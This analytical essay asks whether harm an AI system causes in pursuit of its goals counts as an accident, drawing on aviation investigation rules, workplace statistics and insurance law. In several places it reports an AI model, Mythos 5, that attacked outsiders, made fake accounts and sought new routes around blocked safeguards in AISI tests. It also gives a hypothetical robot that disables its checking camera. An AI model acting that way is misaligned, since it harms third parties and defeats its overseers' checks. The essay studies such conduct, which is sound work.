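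Suppose a flaw has a one-in-a-million chance of being triggered in each use and costs £10 million each time it is. The expected loss is £10 per use if only chance triggers it, but £10 million if an attacker who knows about the flaw triggers it deliberately. A safety engineer therefore tries to minimise the average loss over likely conditions, while a security engineer tries to minimise the largest loss an opponent could cause, which mathematicians call a minimax problem.

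Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the distinction with a message that Alice sends Bob over a noisy line. She adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives. If noise has changed the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ, so the checksum is a good safety device. It is nearly useless for security, because an eavesdropper who rewrites the message can calculate a new checksum to match. To prevent this, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

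There was also a reason to keep safety and security knowledge apart. Qi and colleagues note that when the United States considered sharing nuclear techniques with other countries, safety techniques were often easier to share, because information about security could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Publishing how things fail helps safety engineers but often doesn't help guards. Safety and security measures can even conflict, and Karanikas cites the locked cockpit door, a security measure, as an example.

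An AI system that pursues a goal looks for actions that serve that goal, and the loss is whatever results from them. It therefore differs from noise, and also from the eavesdropper, because it isn't looking for the largest loss. Minimising the average loss over ordinary conditions will be too optimistic if the system can find the one unusual input that gets it past a check, but assuming the worst possible loss will often be too pessimistic, because most of the damage a system could do wouldn't help it reach its goal.

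The recorded cases have features of both safety and security risks. Researchers could measure how often each model attacked under fixed conditions, which resembles measuring a failure rate. But Mythos 5 also looked for another route when the permitted ones failed, which a natural hazard such as lightning doesn't do. Attack rates are still worth measuring, but a rate measured before a new safeguard goes in may be a poor guide to what the system will do afterwards.

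A camera that detects mess is a fair check on a cleaning robot that sometimes misses a spot, but not on one that can raise its score by switching the camera off. Like the eavesdropper, such a robot defeats the check by changing what the camera measures. Security methods are appropriate against such behaviour because the system adapts, and this reason holds whether or not anyone calls the resulting harm an accident.

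### AI safety and AI security

AI researchers have mostly adopted the older distinction between safety and security, and classed goal-directed harm under safety. Lin and colleagues define AI safety as the property of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes", and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks. They class misaligned objectives as non-malicious failures, along with software bugs and specification errors. The adversaries they list are hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders. They suggest that in safety work the "adversary" is often just complexity or uncertainty.

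This is consistent if only human intent counts. But their own example gives a reason to doubt that the classification can also determine which tools to use. Alice needs a secret key because the eavesdropper adapts to the checksum, not because the eavesdropper has bad intentions. If a misaligned system adapts to a safeguard in the same way, classifying it under safety should not limit its overseers to checksums.

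Qi and colleagues also place rogue AI, resistance to shutdown and power-seeking under safety, since in each case the AI system harms the outside world. They are less strict about methods, observing that safety researchers increasingly have to consider adversarial threats. They also acknowledge a grey area between adversarial and ordinary use, where people give a chatbot provocative inputs out of curiosity or for fun.

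They worry mainly that loose definitions leave work undone. A safety programme at the US National Science Foundation excluded research on securing learning systems against adversaries. In one developer's technical report on a language model, they counted 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security". Translation adds to the difficulty because Chinese, Russian and French each use a single word for both ideas. Countries could sign an agreement on "AI safety" with different ideas of what it covers.

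Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that much of what companies now call safety is closer to security. The argument concerns frontier safety frameworks, documents in which AI companies set out which dangerous capabilities they will watch for and what safeguards they will then apply. Singhal acknowledges that engineers often use intent to distinguish safety from security, but also uses a definition from computing that doesn't depend on intent. A security policy divides a system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and a breach occurs when the system enters an unauthorised state. A developer that writes rules for a model and checks whether the model follows them is therefore enforcing a security policy. Safety, by contrast, depends on whether the risk from the whole system, including the people who use it, is tolerable to society.

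On this definition, Mythos 5's attack was a breach regardless of what the model intended. Singhal dislikes this result and thinks that saying a model "went rogue" blames the machine for gaps in the judgement of the people who trained it, wrote its principles and set its limits. That is a fair warning about responsibility, but a weaker objection to the safeguards. A developer can plan for a model that works around its controls without treating the model as the sole culprit, just as a zoo that builds a strong fence because tigers test fences is still responsible if one escapes. Singhal accepts that such controls can reduce real risks, though they cannot show that the whole system is safe.

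The most direct challenge to using intent to separate safety from security comes from philosophy. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, whether or not those harms are intended. They find something like this idea throughout the field and cite Amodei and colleagues' 2016 paper as an example, although that paper's definition covered only unintended behaviour.

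They also reject the idea that AI safety is just a branch of safety engineering. They agree that much technical work on AI is safety engineering, and they do not object to its methods. But they argue that defining the field by those methods would exclude other work that reduces harm, such as philosophical study of what AI systems should value, or proposals to license the largest models. How the field is defined influences who gets funding and whom governments consult.

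A company cannot use a definition this broad to decide whether a problem should go to its reliability engineers or its security team, which need different skills. Harding and Kirk-Giannini wanted to define a field of research, not to classify incidents. By their standard, work to stop an agent from creating fake accounts counts as AI safety whether the agent's conduct was an accident, an attack or something in between.

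## Do any safety fields already count a deliberate act as an accident?

At least two fields do. The international rules for investigating air accidents cover cases where a pilot crashes an airliner on purpose, and the main statistical definitions of an accident at work include assaults. In both fields, intent mostly affects how officials handle a case after they have counted it as an accident.

### The aviation definition

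*Annex 13* (2024), published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, sets out the rules for investigating air accidents. For an aircraft with people on board, it defines an accident by when the event happens and what results, without using the word "unintended". The event must happen between the moment anyone boards "with the intention of flight" and the moment everyone has left. Somebody must die or be seriously injured, or the aircraft must be significantly damaged, go missing or be completely inaccessible.

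Intent does matter in the first of these clauses, which excludes injuries that are "self-inflicted or inflicted by other persons", along with deaths from natural causes and injuries to stowaways hiding outside the normal passenger and crew areas. If one passenger stabs another and the aircraft lands undamaged, no accident has occurred. The clauses on damage and missing aircraft have no such exception.

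On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 waited until the captain had left the cockpit and then set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. He kept the door locked while people outside called to him and pounded on it. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

| Clause in Annex 13 | Does it have an exception for intent? | Germanwings 9525 |
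|---|---|---|
| **Death or serious injury** | Yes, for injuries that people inflict on themselves or others | Read literally, the exception covers everyone on board. The co-pilot killed himself and 149 others. |
| **Damage to the aircraft** | No | The clause applies, because the impact destroyed the aircraft. |
| **Aircraft missing or inaccessible** | No | The clause does not apply, because investigators reached the wreckage the next day. |

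Meeting one clause is enough, so the crash was an accident. Someone could argue that the exception in the first clause was meant for fights and suicides during a flight, not for a crash, but the crash would still be an accident.

The first clause also favours counting goal-directed harm as an accident, because its exception mentions only "persons". If an AI system controlling an aircraft chose a manoeuvre that it predicted would injure a passenger, the injury would still count as an accident unless ICAO accepted that the system was a person. The drafters presumably did not have AI systems in mind.

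### Who counts Germanwings as an accident

Aviation organisations nevertheless disagree about such cases. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Sabotage/Intentional Acts* states that intentional acts are not accidents under ICAO's definition, but this is true only of the definition's injury clause. The Foundation still includes the Germanwings crash in its count of fatal accidents.

A joint team from ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, an industry and government group, reads the definition differently. Its list of occurrence categories, CAST/ICAO (2017), has a "security related" category for criminal acts that result in accidents or incidents under Annex 13, such as suicide and sabotage. The team acknowledges that some organisations don't consider these events accidents, but includes them "for prevention purposes only" because the consequences are similar. ICAO also tells coders to record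 every suicide in this category rather than as "controlled flight into terrain", the usual category when a working aircraft hits the ground under its crew's control.

The airlines' trade association leaves deliberate acts out of its accident figures. IATA (2016) excluded the Germanwings crash and Metrojet 9268, a suspected terrorist attack, from its 2015 statistics as "deliberate acts of unlawful interference". The two crashes killed 374 people. Fatal accidents in the previous five years had killed an average of 504 people a year, so the exclusion made 2015 look much safer. Leaving such crashes out is defensible if the figures are meant to measure how well airlines fly and maintain their aircraft, but a passenger who wants to know the chance of dying on a flight needs a figure that includes these deaths.

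IATA's 2025 safety report calls sabotage and acts of war "non-operational accidents" in its glossary. It explains that violence is considered a matter of security rather than flight safety. The report's fatality count covers only operational accidents, so it leaves out people killed in these events.

### What the French investigators did

The BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigator, was in charge of the case. Its *Final Report* (2016) calls the event an "accident" on the title page and has the heading "Deliberate flight into terrain" on its summary, so the BEA evidently thought a deliberate act could be an accident.

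After listening to the cockpit voice recording, the investigators concluded that an act of unlawful interference was probably involved. European law then required them to pass the relevant evidence to the judicial authorities at once, but let them decide whether to continue their own investigation, and they chose to continue.

The BEA attributed the collision to the "deliberate and planned action" of the co-pilot, but it also asked why he was still flying. He had a history of severe depression. His symptoms had returned about three months before the crash, and a doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks before it. Medical certification relied on pilots to report any decline in their health between examinations, and he reported nothing. The BEA thought that he probably feared losing his licence, that he had no insurance against the loss of income, and that German rules did not make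 clear when a doctor could break medical confidentiality to protect the public.

All eleven of the BEA's recommendations concern these medical and social conditions. They include psychiatric follow-up for pilots with a history of mental illness, measures to soften the financial effects of losing a licence, clearer rules for doctors, and support groups run by fellow pilots. All of them still apply if the crash is classed as a crime. An ordinary safety investigation into a deliberate act can therefore produce practical advice, provided it looks beyond the person who acted.

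The BEA was more cautious about the door. Regulators had required reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they assumed the threat would come from the passenger cabin, and the reinforced door kept the captain out. The BEA considered fingerprint locks, keys for pilots who step out, and moving the toilet inside the secure area. It recommended none of them, because it judged an attack from the cabin the greater danger and thought these designs would weaken security or add cost for little benefit to security.

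### Two people in the cockpit

Airlines had a quicker remedy, which was never to leave a pilot alone in the cockpit. American rules already required a second crew member to stay there when one pilot left. According to AIN (2015), Lufthansa's chief executive said two days after the crash that the company saw no reason to change its policy. Lufthansa adopted the rule the next day, when the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also recommended it.

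The BEA thought the rule would make suicide harder but not impossible. A flight attendant could open the door, and another person's presence might interrupt a suicidal person's train of thought. But in 1994, the captain of a Royal Air Maroc flight deliberately crashed the plane with the co-pilot beside him, killing 44 people. Giving another person access to the flight deck could also create a new security risk.

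In 2016, EASA let each airline decide whether to require two people in the cockpit. SWISS dropped the rule in 2017 after consulting the other airlines in the Lufthansa group, according to Le News' *Swiss no longer thinks two people are needed in the cockpit* (2017). Airport Technology quotes the airline as saying that the rule posed additional risks to daily flight operations.

EASA changed its position again in May 2026. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) reinstates two people in the cockpit as the preferred approach but does not require it. Regulators may accept an alternative if an airline shows that it is equally safe. The two-person rule is mandatory in countries including the United States, China and Japan, and some European airlines had kept it voluntarily. Experience in those countries and at those airlines suggested that the rule's risks did not outweigh those of a pilot being locked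 out.

The main reason had changed, however. EASA now wants a second person there mostly in case the remaining pilot becomes incapacitated, for example by fainting, and it relies chiefly on medical checks and psychological support to prevent deliberate crashes. The same precaution addresses both dangers, so an airline doesn't have to decide which of them it is guarding against before adopting it. It doesn't address them equally well, though. An unconscious pilot won't resist when a flight attendant opens the door, but a determined one might. The cause of a loss can therefore be irrelevant to whether a safeguard is worth having and still affect how much protection it gives. (Insiders of this kind are also a general problem for safeguards that rely on backups.)

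### When criminal investigators take the lead

The United States gives intent a larger role, but only after an investigation has begun. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) normally has priority over other federal agencies. Under the U.S. Code (2011), it must give up that priority to the Federal Bureau of Investigation if the Attorney General, after consulting the Board's chairman, finds good reason to suspect that an "intentional criminal act" caused the accident. The statute still calls the event an accident in such cases, and the Board keeps its authority to continue investigating.

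The French and American arrangements both allow a safety investigation and a criminal one into the same crash. They differ mainly in which investigation takes priority. That can matter a great deal, because whoever has priority may control the wreckage and the witnesses.

Aviation safety rules do not simply exclude deliberate acts, since safety investigators still investigate accidents in which unlawful interference is suspected. Thormodsson (2026), in *Update from ICAO Accident Investigation Section*, reports that recent accidents of this kind raised doubts about whether the investigators could work independently and thoroughly. An amendment to ICAO's Annex 13 that applies from November 2028 is meant to strengthen their independence. A state can, for example, hand the investigation to another state or invite ICAO or other states to observe.

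### Violence at work

Labour statisticians count deliberate acts as accidents more explicitly. In 1998, an International Labour Organization conference defined an occupational accident as "an unexpected and unplanned occurrence, including acts of violence", that arises from or in connection with work and causes a worker's injury, disease or death. A robber plans a robbery, so the definition makes sense only if "unplanned" means unplanned by the injured worker or the employer. Some courts have reasoned similarly in insurance disputes over deliberate acts.

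Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, defines an accident at work as a discrete occurrence in the course of work that leads to physical or mental harm, whether or not anyone planned it. It counts injuries from other people's deliberate acts, such as a robber shooting a bank clerk, but excludes injuries that workers deliberately inflict on themselves.

Eurostat's coding scheme preserves information about intent through separate entries for violence between colleagues and violence from outsiders, much as the aviation categories have an entry for security. Researchers can count all injuries or only those from assaults, which they could not do if the data excluded assaults.

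Suppose an AI system directing warehouse robots sends one through an area where people are working because the route is faster, and the robot breaks a worker's leg. The injury would count under either definition, and nobody would need to determine whether the system intended anything. But these definitions cover only harm to workers, so Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into a stranger's software would not have appeared in the figures even if it had succeeded, unless it had also injured somebody at work.

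### Why these definitions don't wait for intent

In aviation, Annex 13 requires the state where an accident occurs to investigate it, for the sole purpose of preventing other accidents and not to assign blame or liability. If investigators suspect unlawful interference, they must immediately inform the aviation security authorities, a duty that arises only once an investigation has begun.

If accident investigations excluded every deliberate act, officials would have to know whether a crash was deliberate before they began investigating it. Air traffic controllers told the BEA about the Germanwings crash roughly half an hour after it happened. The BEA received the voice recorder, its first strong evidence of a deliberate act, the next day. Sometimes investigators never find the answer. When a SilkAir flight crashed in Indonesia in 1997, killing 104 people, investigators found no technical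 problem that could explain it. In 1999, an EgyptAir co-pilot put his aircraft into a dive over the Atlantic, and investigators could not determine why.

The same reasoning applies to AI incidents, where intent is even harder to establish. Even after many replays of the run, AISI and Anthropic could not determine what Mythos 5 had taken into account during the original attack. If an incident rule excluded deliberate conduct by an AI system, reporting would depend on the system's intent, which only an investigation might establish.

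Workplace statistics have the simpler purpose of measuring how many workers get hurt. A broken leg keeps someone off work for just as long whether a colleague caused it accidentally or deliberately.

### How far the precedent goes

In both fields, however, the one who acts deliberately is a person, whom a court can punish. Annex 13 can forbid investigators to assign blame partly because it keeps their work separate from court proceedings, which can assign it. Statisticians can record a stabbing as an accident at work without suggesting that the attacker should go free, because the police investigate the crime separately.

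Prosecutors cannot charge an AI system. The American handover rule requires an intentional criminal act, so it would probably not apply when an AI system chose a harmful step, unless a human had also committed a crime. If officials used the aviation definition for AI incidents without a second process to examine what the developer and deployer had done, calling the harm an accident could mean that nobody is held responsible for it.

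This difference is real, but the Germanwings crash shows that it can be overstated. The co-pilot died in the crash, so no court could punish him either. Any remaining legal responsibility had to lie with people who had not wanted the crash, as it would after most goal-directed harm by an AI system.

The precedent is a weaker guide to prevention. Much of the BEA's advice depends on facts about human pilots, who worry about their income, confide in colleagues and may admit to an illness if it won't end their careers. A developer cannot offer an AI system insurance against losing its licence, so would have to rely more on changes to the system's training and on safeguards that don't need the system's cooperation.

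## How does insurance law treat an accident caused by another agent's deliberate act?

A robbery can count as an accident at work because neither the worker nor the employer planned it. Judges have long reasoned similarly about insurance. Under the viewpoint rule, they usually judge whether an event was an accident from the standpoint of the insured, whatever another agent intended.

### What a liability policy covers

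A business buys general liability insurance in case it becomes liable for an outsider's injury or for damage to an outsider's property. The insurer promises to pay the damages and to defend the business in court. The promise to defend is broader, because it applies as soon as somebody files a lawsuit whose allegations might fall within the policy, even if the allegations later prove false.

A typical American policy covers injury or damage only if an "occurrence" caused it, and defines an occurrence as an accident. The definition usually includes repeated exposure to harmful conditions, so the accident need not be sudden. The policy also excludes injury or damage "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". Without that exclusion, a shopkeeper could set fire to a rival's shop and have the insurer compensate the rival.

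### An employer and its employee

The California Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Liberty Surplus Insurance Corporation v. Ledesma & Meyer Construction Company* illustrates how the rule works when someone other than the insured acts on purpose. Ledesma & Meyer assigned an employee to a project at a middle school. A 13-year-old student there later sued the company, alleging that the employee had sexually abused her and that the company had been negligent in hiring, retaining and supervising him.

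The company's insurer, Liberty, defended it provisionally but asked a federal court to declare that the policy did not apply, and the court agreed. The issue depended on state law, so the federal appeals judges asked California's highest court whether a lawsuit alleges an "occurrence" when an outsider sues an employer for negligently hiring, retaining and supervising an employee who deliberately injured that outsider.

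The trial court had accepted two arguments for the insurer. The first was that hiring and supervising are deliberate acts, which don't become accidents just because the employer didn't intend the injury. The second was that hiring and supervising only created the potential for the injury, so they were too remote from it.

The California Supreme Court rejected both. On remoteness, it held that ordinary negligence law determines what counts as a cause. Under that law, conduct causes an injury if it is a "substantial factor" in producing it, and California courts had already recognised that careless hiring or supervision can be a substantial factor in abuse by an employee.

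The court applied an older rule that a deliberate act by the insured is not an accident unless some "additional, unexpected, independent, and unforeseen happening" produces the damage. The company had hired the man deliberately, but his abuse of a student could be such a happening from the company's point of view. The court also reasoned that an insurer who covers accidents promises to cover negligence. If an employee's intent ruled out an accident, employers would have no cover for negligent supervision whenever an employee did harm on purpose, even though the law lets victims sue employers for that negligence.

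The employee could not have insured himself against this liability, because Californian law does not allow insurance for wilful acts. The same abuse was therefore a wilful act on his part, but could still be an accident in the claim against the company. (The court decided only that the lawsuit might fall within the policy, not that the company had been negligent.)

Justice Liu agreed with the result but thought the majority was wrong to say that "accident" refers to the conduct of the insured. He reasoned that the company had hired and supervised the man deliberately, so the accident was the abuse and the resulting injury, which the company had neither expected nor planned. Liu's version is clearer and easier to apply to AI, because it doesn't require treating a developer's decision to train or release a system as an accident.

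### One event, different viewpoints

In *Agoado Realty Corp. v. United International Insurance Company* (2000), the New York Court of Appeals extended the same reasoning to an attack by a stranger. An unknown attacker murdered a tenant, and the tenant's estate sued the landlords for poor security. The court held that the murder was an accident because it was unexpected, unusual and unforeseen from the landlords' point of view. For the same reason, the exclusion for expected or intended injury did not apply.

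A deliberate act can count as an accident when the insured is the victim. In 2002, a driver deliberately hit pedestrians in Manhattan, killing one, and later pleaded guilty to murder. In *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v Langan*, the New York Court of Appeals held that the death was an accident under the victim's own motor policy. New York Appellate Digest summarises a later case in which a deliberate crash was not an accident for the insurer of the driver who caused it, but was an accident under the policy of the driver who died.

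British judges had reached similar results much earlier, under statutes that compensated workers and their families for accidents at work. In *Nisbet v Rayne and Burn* (1910), a man had murdered a colliery cashier on a train. According to British Transport Police, the court treated the murder as an accident arising from the cashier's job, which involved more than ordinary risk, and his widow received compensation.

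It sounds odd to call a murder an accident, as Lord Justice Farwell recognised. A 1928 article in the newspaper archive Papers Past, about whether Desdemona's murder in *Othello* was an accident, quotes his explanation. He said people resist the word because "the horror of the crime dominates the imagination", so they describe the event in terms of the criminal. The fake accounts in AISI's test may have a similar effect. The deception is so striking that it seems natural to describe the event from the agent's point of view, even when the question is what AISI intended.

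In *Trim v Kelly* (1914), the House of Lords held that a schoolmaster in Ireland who was killed in an attack by pupils had died by accident. Papers Past's *"Accidental" Murder* reports that he had caught one pupil stealing and stopped others from playing in a shed, and that the boys planned the attack to get even. Three of the seven judges dissented, according to the summary in *Board of Management of Trim Joint District School v Kelly*. A Scottish court had earlier refused to call an assault an accident, in a case that the 1928 article links to a strike at a wood yard.

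These older cases support the insurance rule less strongly than they appear to. In *Hawley v Luminar Leisure* (2006), the English Court of Appeal doubted that it was safe to rely on them when interpreting an insurance policy. One of the judges in *Trim* had said that courts should read the compensation statute more generously towards workers than they would read an insurance contract.

*Hawley* reached a similar result with different reasoning. A nightclub doorman punched a customer, causing permanent brain damage. The doorman's employer, a security firm, had insurance for "accidental bodily injury", and its insurers argued that the court should attribute the doorman's state of mind to the firm. The judges refused, because although the law may require an employer to pay for what an employee did, this does not mean that the employer shared the employee's intention. They thought the answer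 would very probably be different if the firm's directors had adopted a deliberately aggressive policy towards troublesome customers.

### When the other agent is an AI system

In a variation of the earlier example, an AI system sends a warehouse robot among people because the route is faster, and the robot injures a visiting electrician instead of a worker. The electrician sues the warehouse company, which is the deployer.

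The court judges whether the injury was an accident from the company's viewpoint, because the company is the insured. The company installed the system on purpose, just as Ledesma & Meyer hired its employee on purpose. If nobody at the company expected the system to send robots among people, the system's choice of route is an additional, unexpected happening, and the injury is an accident. The exclusion does not apply, because the company neither expected nor intended the injury. The court does not have to decide whether an AI system can intend anything.

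The injury can also be an accident from the company's standpoint whether the system is more like a tool or an employee. The law currently treats it as a tool. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* notes that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction. It cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who hold that because AI agents lack intentions, responsibility belongs to the people or companies behind them. On this view, the broken leg resembles an injury from a machine that fails unexpectedly. If the system is more like an employee, the case resembles *Liberty* or *Hawley*.

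The difference matters more for whether the company is liable at all. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer wasn't at fault, but a tool can't commit a legal wrong, so the electrician would probably have to show that the company had been careless or rely on product liability law.

Some policies also exclude deliberate acts by employees. In *Burnett or Grant v International Insurance Company of Hanover Ltd* (2021), a man had died after a door steward in Aberdeen held him by the neck. The steward's employer had a policy that excluded liability arising from "deliberate acts" by the firm or its employees. The UK Supreme Court held that the exclusion covered only acts intended to cause injury, so neither recklessness nor applying the neck hold on purpose was enough. The insurer had to pay because no court had found that the steward meant to injure anyone.

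Even if an AI system counted as an employee under such a clause, an insurer would struggle to rely on the clause in the warehouse case. The system selected a fast route, and breaking somebody's leg did not make the route faster.

### When does a known tendency make harm "expected"?

The company's knowledge could be a bigger problem for its insurance claim than its intent. If the system's developer had warned that the system sometimes sends robots too close to people, an insurer might argue that the company expected the injury.

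The insurer would need more than a foreseeable risk. People are often negligent precisely because they fail to guard against a risk that they should have foreseen, so if every foreseeable injury were "expected", the exclusion would remove much of the cover for negligence. The California Supreme Court discussed an earlier case in which a man sued the mother of his Little League baseball coach for failing to prevent the coach from abusing him in her home. An exclusion for intentional acts did not remove her cover, although the claim was that she had reason to believe the abuse was happening. (The court did not consider in that case whether the abuse was an accident, because nobody had raised the point.)

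At the other extreme, a company whose logs record robots hitting people every week, and which has changed nothing, can hardly call the next injury unexpected. Test results fall in between, and they should carry more weight the more closely the test resembles the actual use. A deployer who knew how often Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in simulated cybersecurity challenges, and gave it similar tasks with open internet access, would have trouble calling an attack unexpected. The same knowledge would count for much less against a deployer who used the model to draft invoices.

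The viewpoint rule gives companies a reason to test less, because a company that tests its system thoroughly learns more about what to expect and may therefore find it harder to call the harm an accident. Insurers can reduce the problem by requiring tests before they sell cover, but the rule does not oblige them to.

### Why a developer's position may be weaker

A developer's insurer has an additional argument, because the developer designed the system as well as releasing it. In February 2026, the Delaware Superior Court applied California law to a dispute between Meta and its insurers over several thousand lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram harmed children. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty to Defend* (2026) explains that the insurers won because the lawsuits concerned Meta's intentional design and operation of its platforms, which the court did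 not regard as an accident.

If the electrician sued the developer of the warehouse system, the developer's insurer could similarly argue that the design worked as intended, because the developer chose to reward speed and the system found fast routes. The developer could reply that it never chose a route through a crowd, so the system's selection of that route was an additional, unexpected happening, like the employee's abuse in *Liberty*.

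A court would have to decide whether the system's choice was separate from its design or just part of how the design operated. Deliberate design alone shouldn't settle that question, because manufacturers design nearly everything they sell on purpose. The California Supreme Court mentioned an older case in which a supplier was entitled to cover when its aluminium doors unexpectedly failed after installation. An AI system that takes a harmful route to its goal has not failed in quite the same way as a door, but if nobody at the developer expected that route, the harm is just as unplanned for the developer.

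The law firm Barnes & Thornburg makes a similar criticism of the Meta ruling in *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities*. The firm says most courts accept that an intentional act can be an occurrence if its result is unexpected and unintended, and it sees no clear reason to treat software design differently from the design of other products. It also points out that the ruling concerned only the duty to defend Meta, not the duty to pay damages. But the duty to defend is broader, so a company that cannot get a defence is unlikely to have its damages paid on the same allegations.

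No court appears to have decided yet whether harm from an AI system's own choice of action is an occurrence. Saxe Doernberger & Vita's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* lists this among the questions courts will probably face, along with whether intentional-act exclusions apply. Legal scholars have written more about who should be liable and what insurance should exist. *Acting with AI* (2026), for example, matches types of harm with types of policy and suggests that harm from "autonomous drift" may need cover written specifically for AI.

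### Exclusions that make intent irrelevant

Insurers can change the contract without waiting for the courts, and they have already done so for violence. In *Agoado*, the New York Court of Appeals distinguished an earlier case in which the policy displaced the viewpoint rule by stating that assault and battery would not count as an accident, whoever committed it.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for violence and for AI in January 2026. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reproduces the wording. The violence exclusion applies to assault or battery "committed by anyone" and to an insured's negligence in hiring or supervising the attacker. Ledesma & Meyer would probably not have been covered if its policy had contained this exclusion.

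The main AI exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI to include any machine-based system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. The exclusion applies regardless of what the insured, the system or anyone else intended.

| Policy wording | Whose intent matters | What happens if an AI agent chooses a harmful step |
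|---|---|---|
| **Injury "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured"** | The insured's | The exclusion does not apply unless the insured expected or intended the injury. |
| **"Deliberate acts" by the firm or its employees, as in *Grant*** | The firm's and its employees' | The exclusion probably does not apply, because the law does not treat the system as an employee. |
| **Assault or battery "committed by anyone"** | The attacker's, if assault requires intent | The result is unclear, because a court would have to decide whether "anyone" includes an AI system. |
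| **Injury "arising out of" generative AI** | Nobody's | The exclusion applies if the system fits the definition, even if the harm was a simple mistake. |

These exclusions matter because many companies may have had cover for AI harm without realising it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far. Insurers call such unstated cover "silent AI". According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), several large insurers have filed their own AI exclusions, and American regulators have approved over 80% of such filings. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* describes even broader "absolute" exclusions in policies that protect company directors, which purport to apply to any use, development or deployment of AI.

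Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover, while American insurers are still focused on exclusions.

Under an AI exclusion, the parties argue about causes and definitions instead of whether the harm was an accident. If a language model directs the warehouse robots, the system clearly fits ISO's definition of generative AI. A simpler program that only calculates routes may not, depending on whether a route counts as a "response". The parties can also argue over how closely AI must be connected with an injury. If a worker asks a chatbot how to stack pallets and the stack falls on someone, the insurer may say that the injury arose out of generative AI, while the company blames the stacking. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions.

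Liability for malicious code like that in AISI's test would more naturally fall under cyber insurance, because such code need not injure anyone or damage physical property. Intent may matter differently there. Carrier Management (2026) reports that insurers are reviewing whether autonomous AI systems fit their policies' definitions of a cyber attacker. If "attacker" meant only a person, the maintainers of a software project could have trouble claiming for what looked to them like an ordinary attack.

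### How far the analogy goes

Under the viewpoint rule, an event can be deliberate from one party's standpoint and an accident from another's. Courts have found that murders and attacks by doormen were accidents from the standpoint of landlords and employers, even though the murderers and doormen chose their acts. An AI system's selection of a harmful step therefore does not by itself prevent goal-directed harm from being an accident.

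But the rule doesn't show that the developer's standpoint is the right one outside insurance. Judges adopt the insured's standpoint because a policy is a contract with the insured, and because people should not be able to insure their own deliberate wrongs. Accident investigators and regulators have no such contract to interpret, so they would need another reason to adopt the developer's standpoint.

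Unlike the employee in *Liberty*, who remained personally liable for the abuse without insurance, an AI system has no money of its own. If an insurer pays everything the deployer and developer owe, the loss may therefore not fall directly on anyone who could have prevented it. The California Supreme Court thought that the threat of liability still deters employers who have insurance, but *Acting with AI* warns that insurance may encourage carelessness unless liability also depends on precautions such as verifying that a system stays within its limits.

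The rule is even less useful for choosing precautions. A gas explosion that kills a tenant and a murder by an intruder can both be accidents from the landlord's standpoint, but preventing them takes different measures, such as a gas detector for the explosion and a stronger lock for the intruder.

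## Can an AI system intend harm in the sense that accident definitions exclude?

A court that applies the viewpoint rule can ignore what an AI system intended, because only the insured's intentions matter. Some safety definitions don't allow this. The IAEA's table of incidents excludes every intentional cause from "accidents", so anyone who classifies an AI agent's conduct under it has to decide whether the agent can intend anything, which depends on what "intend" means.

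### Three meanings of "intend"

People who intend something, in the everyday sense, usually have it consciously in mind. There is no accepted way to tell whether an AI system is conscious of anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or forms of agency that people attribute to them in some contexts.

"Intentionality" here is the philosophical term for being about something, as the word "Paris" is about a city. Grindrod, whose argument the overview discusses, holds that a language model's words are about things because the model produces them by using a match between its internal states and the outside world. Even if Grindrod is right, it doesn't follow that the model does the matching on purpose.

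The philosopher Michael Bratman described intentions by their role in planning. As *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarizes his account, an intention gives an agent the problem of how to carry it out and limits which other intentions the agent can adopt. The agent tracks whether its attempts are succeeding, but it need not intend every side effect it expects. For example, someone who intends to be in Leeds by noon has to find a train, turns down a breakfast meeting in London, and looks for another route if the railway cancels the train. The traveller may also expect the journey to wear out their shoes a little, but doesn't intend it to.

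The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and goals if ascribing them to it reliably predicts what it does. Most people who play against a chess program know nothing about its code, but they can predict its moves quite well by assuming that it wants to win and notices threats to its queen. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance, and he was willing to ascribe beliefs and goals even to a thermostat.

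### Which meaning a safety standard needs

If a definition mentions intent because attackers adapt to safeguards, it doesn't have to require conscious purpose. For example, a lock has to withstand the same attack whether it comes from a burglar or a robot copying the burglar's methods, whatever the robot experiences.

Dennett's test attributes intent to too many systems, including thermostats. A thermostat turns up the heating when somebody opens a window, but it won't look for another heater if somebody unplugs the first, so people can control it without a security team.

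Bratman's account comes closest, because a planner that tracks its own progress can notice when a safeguard blocks it and look for another way. Many AI agents have the parts needed to plan like this. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes language agents, which combine a language model with files that record the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language. The language agents in Smallville, a simulated town, decide what to do by observing, reflecting and planning.

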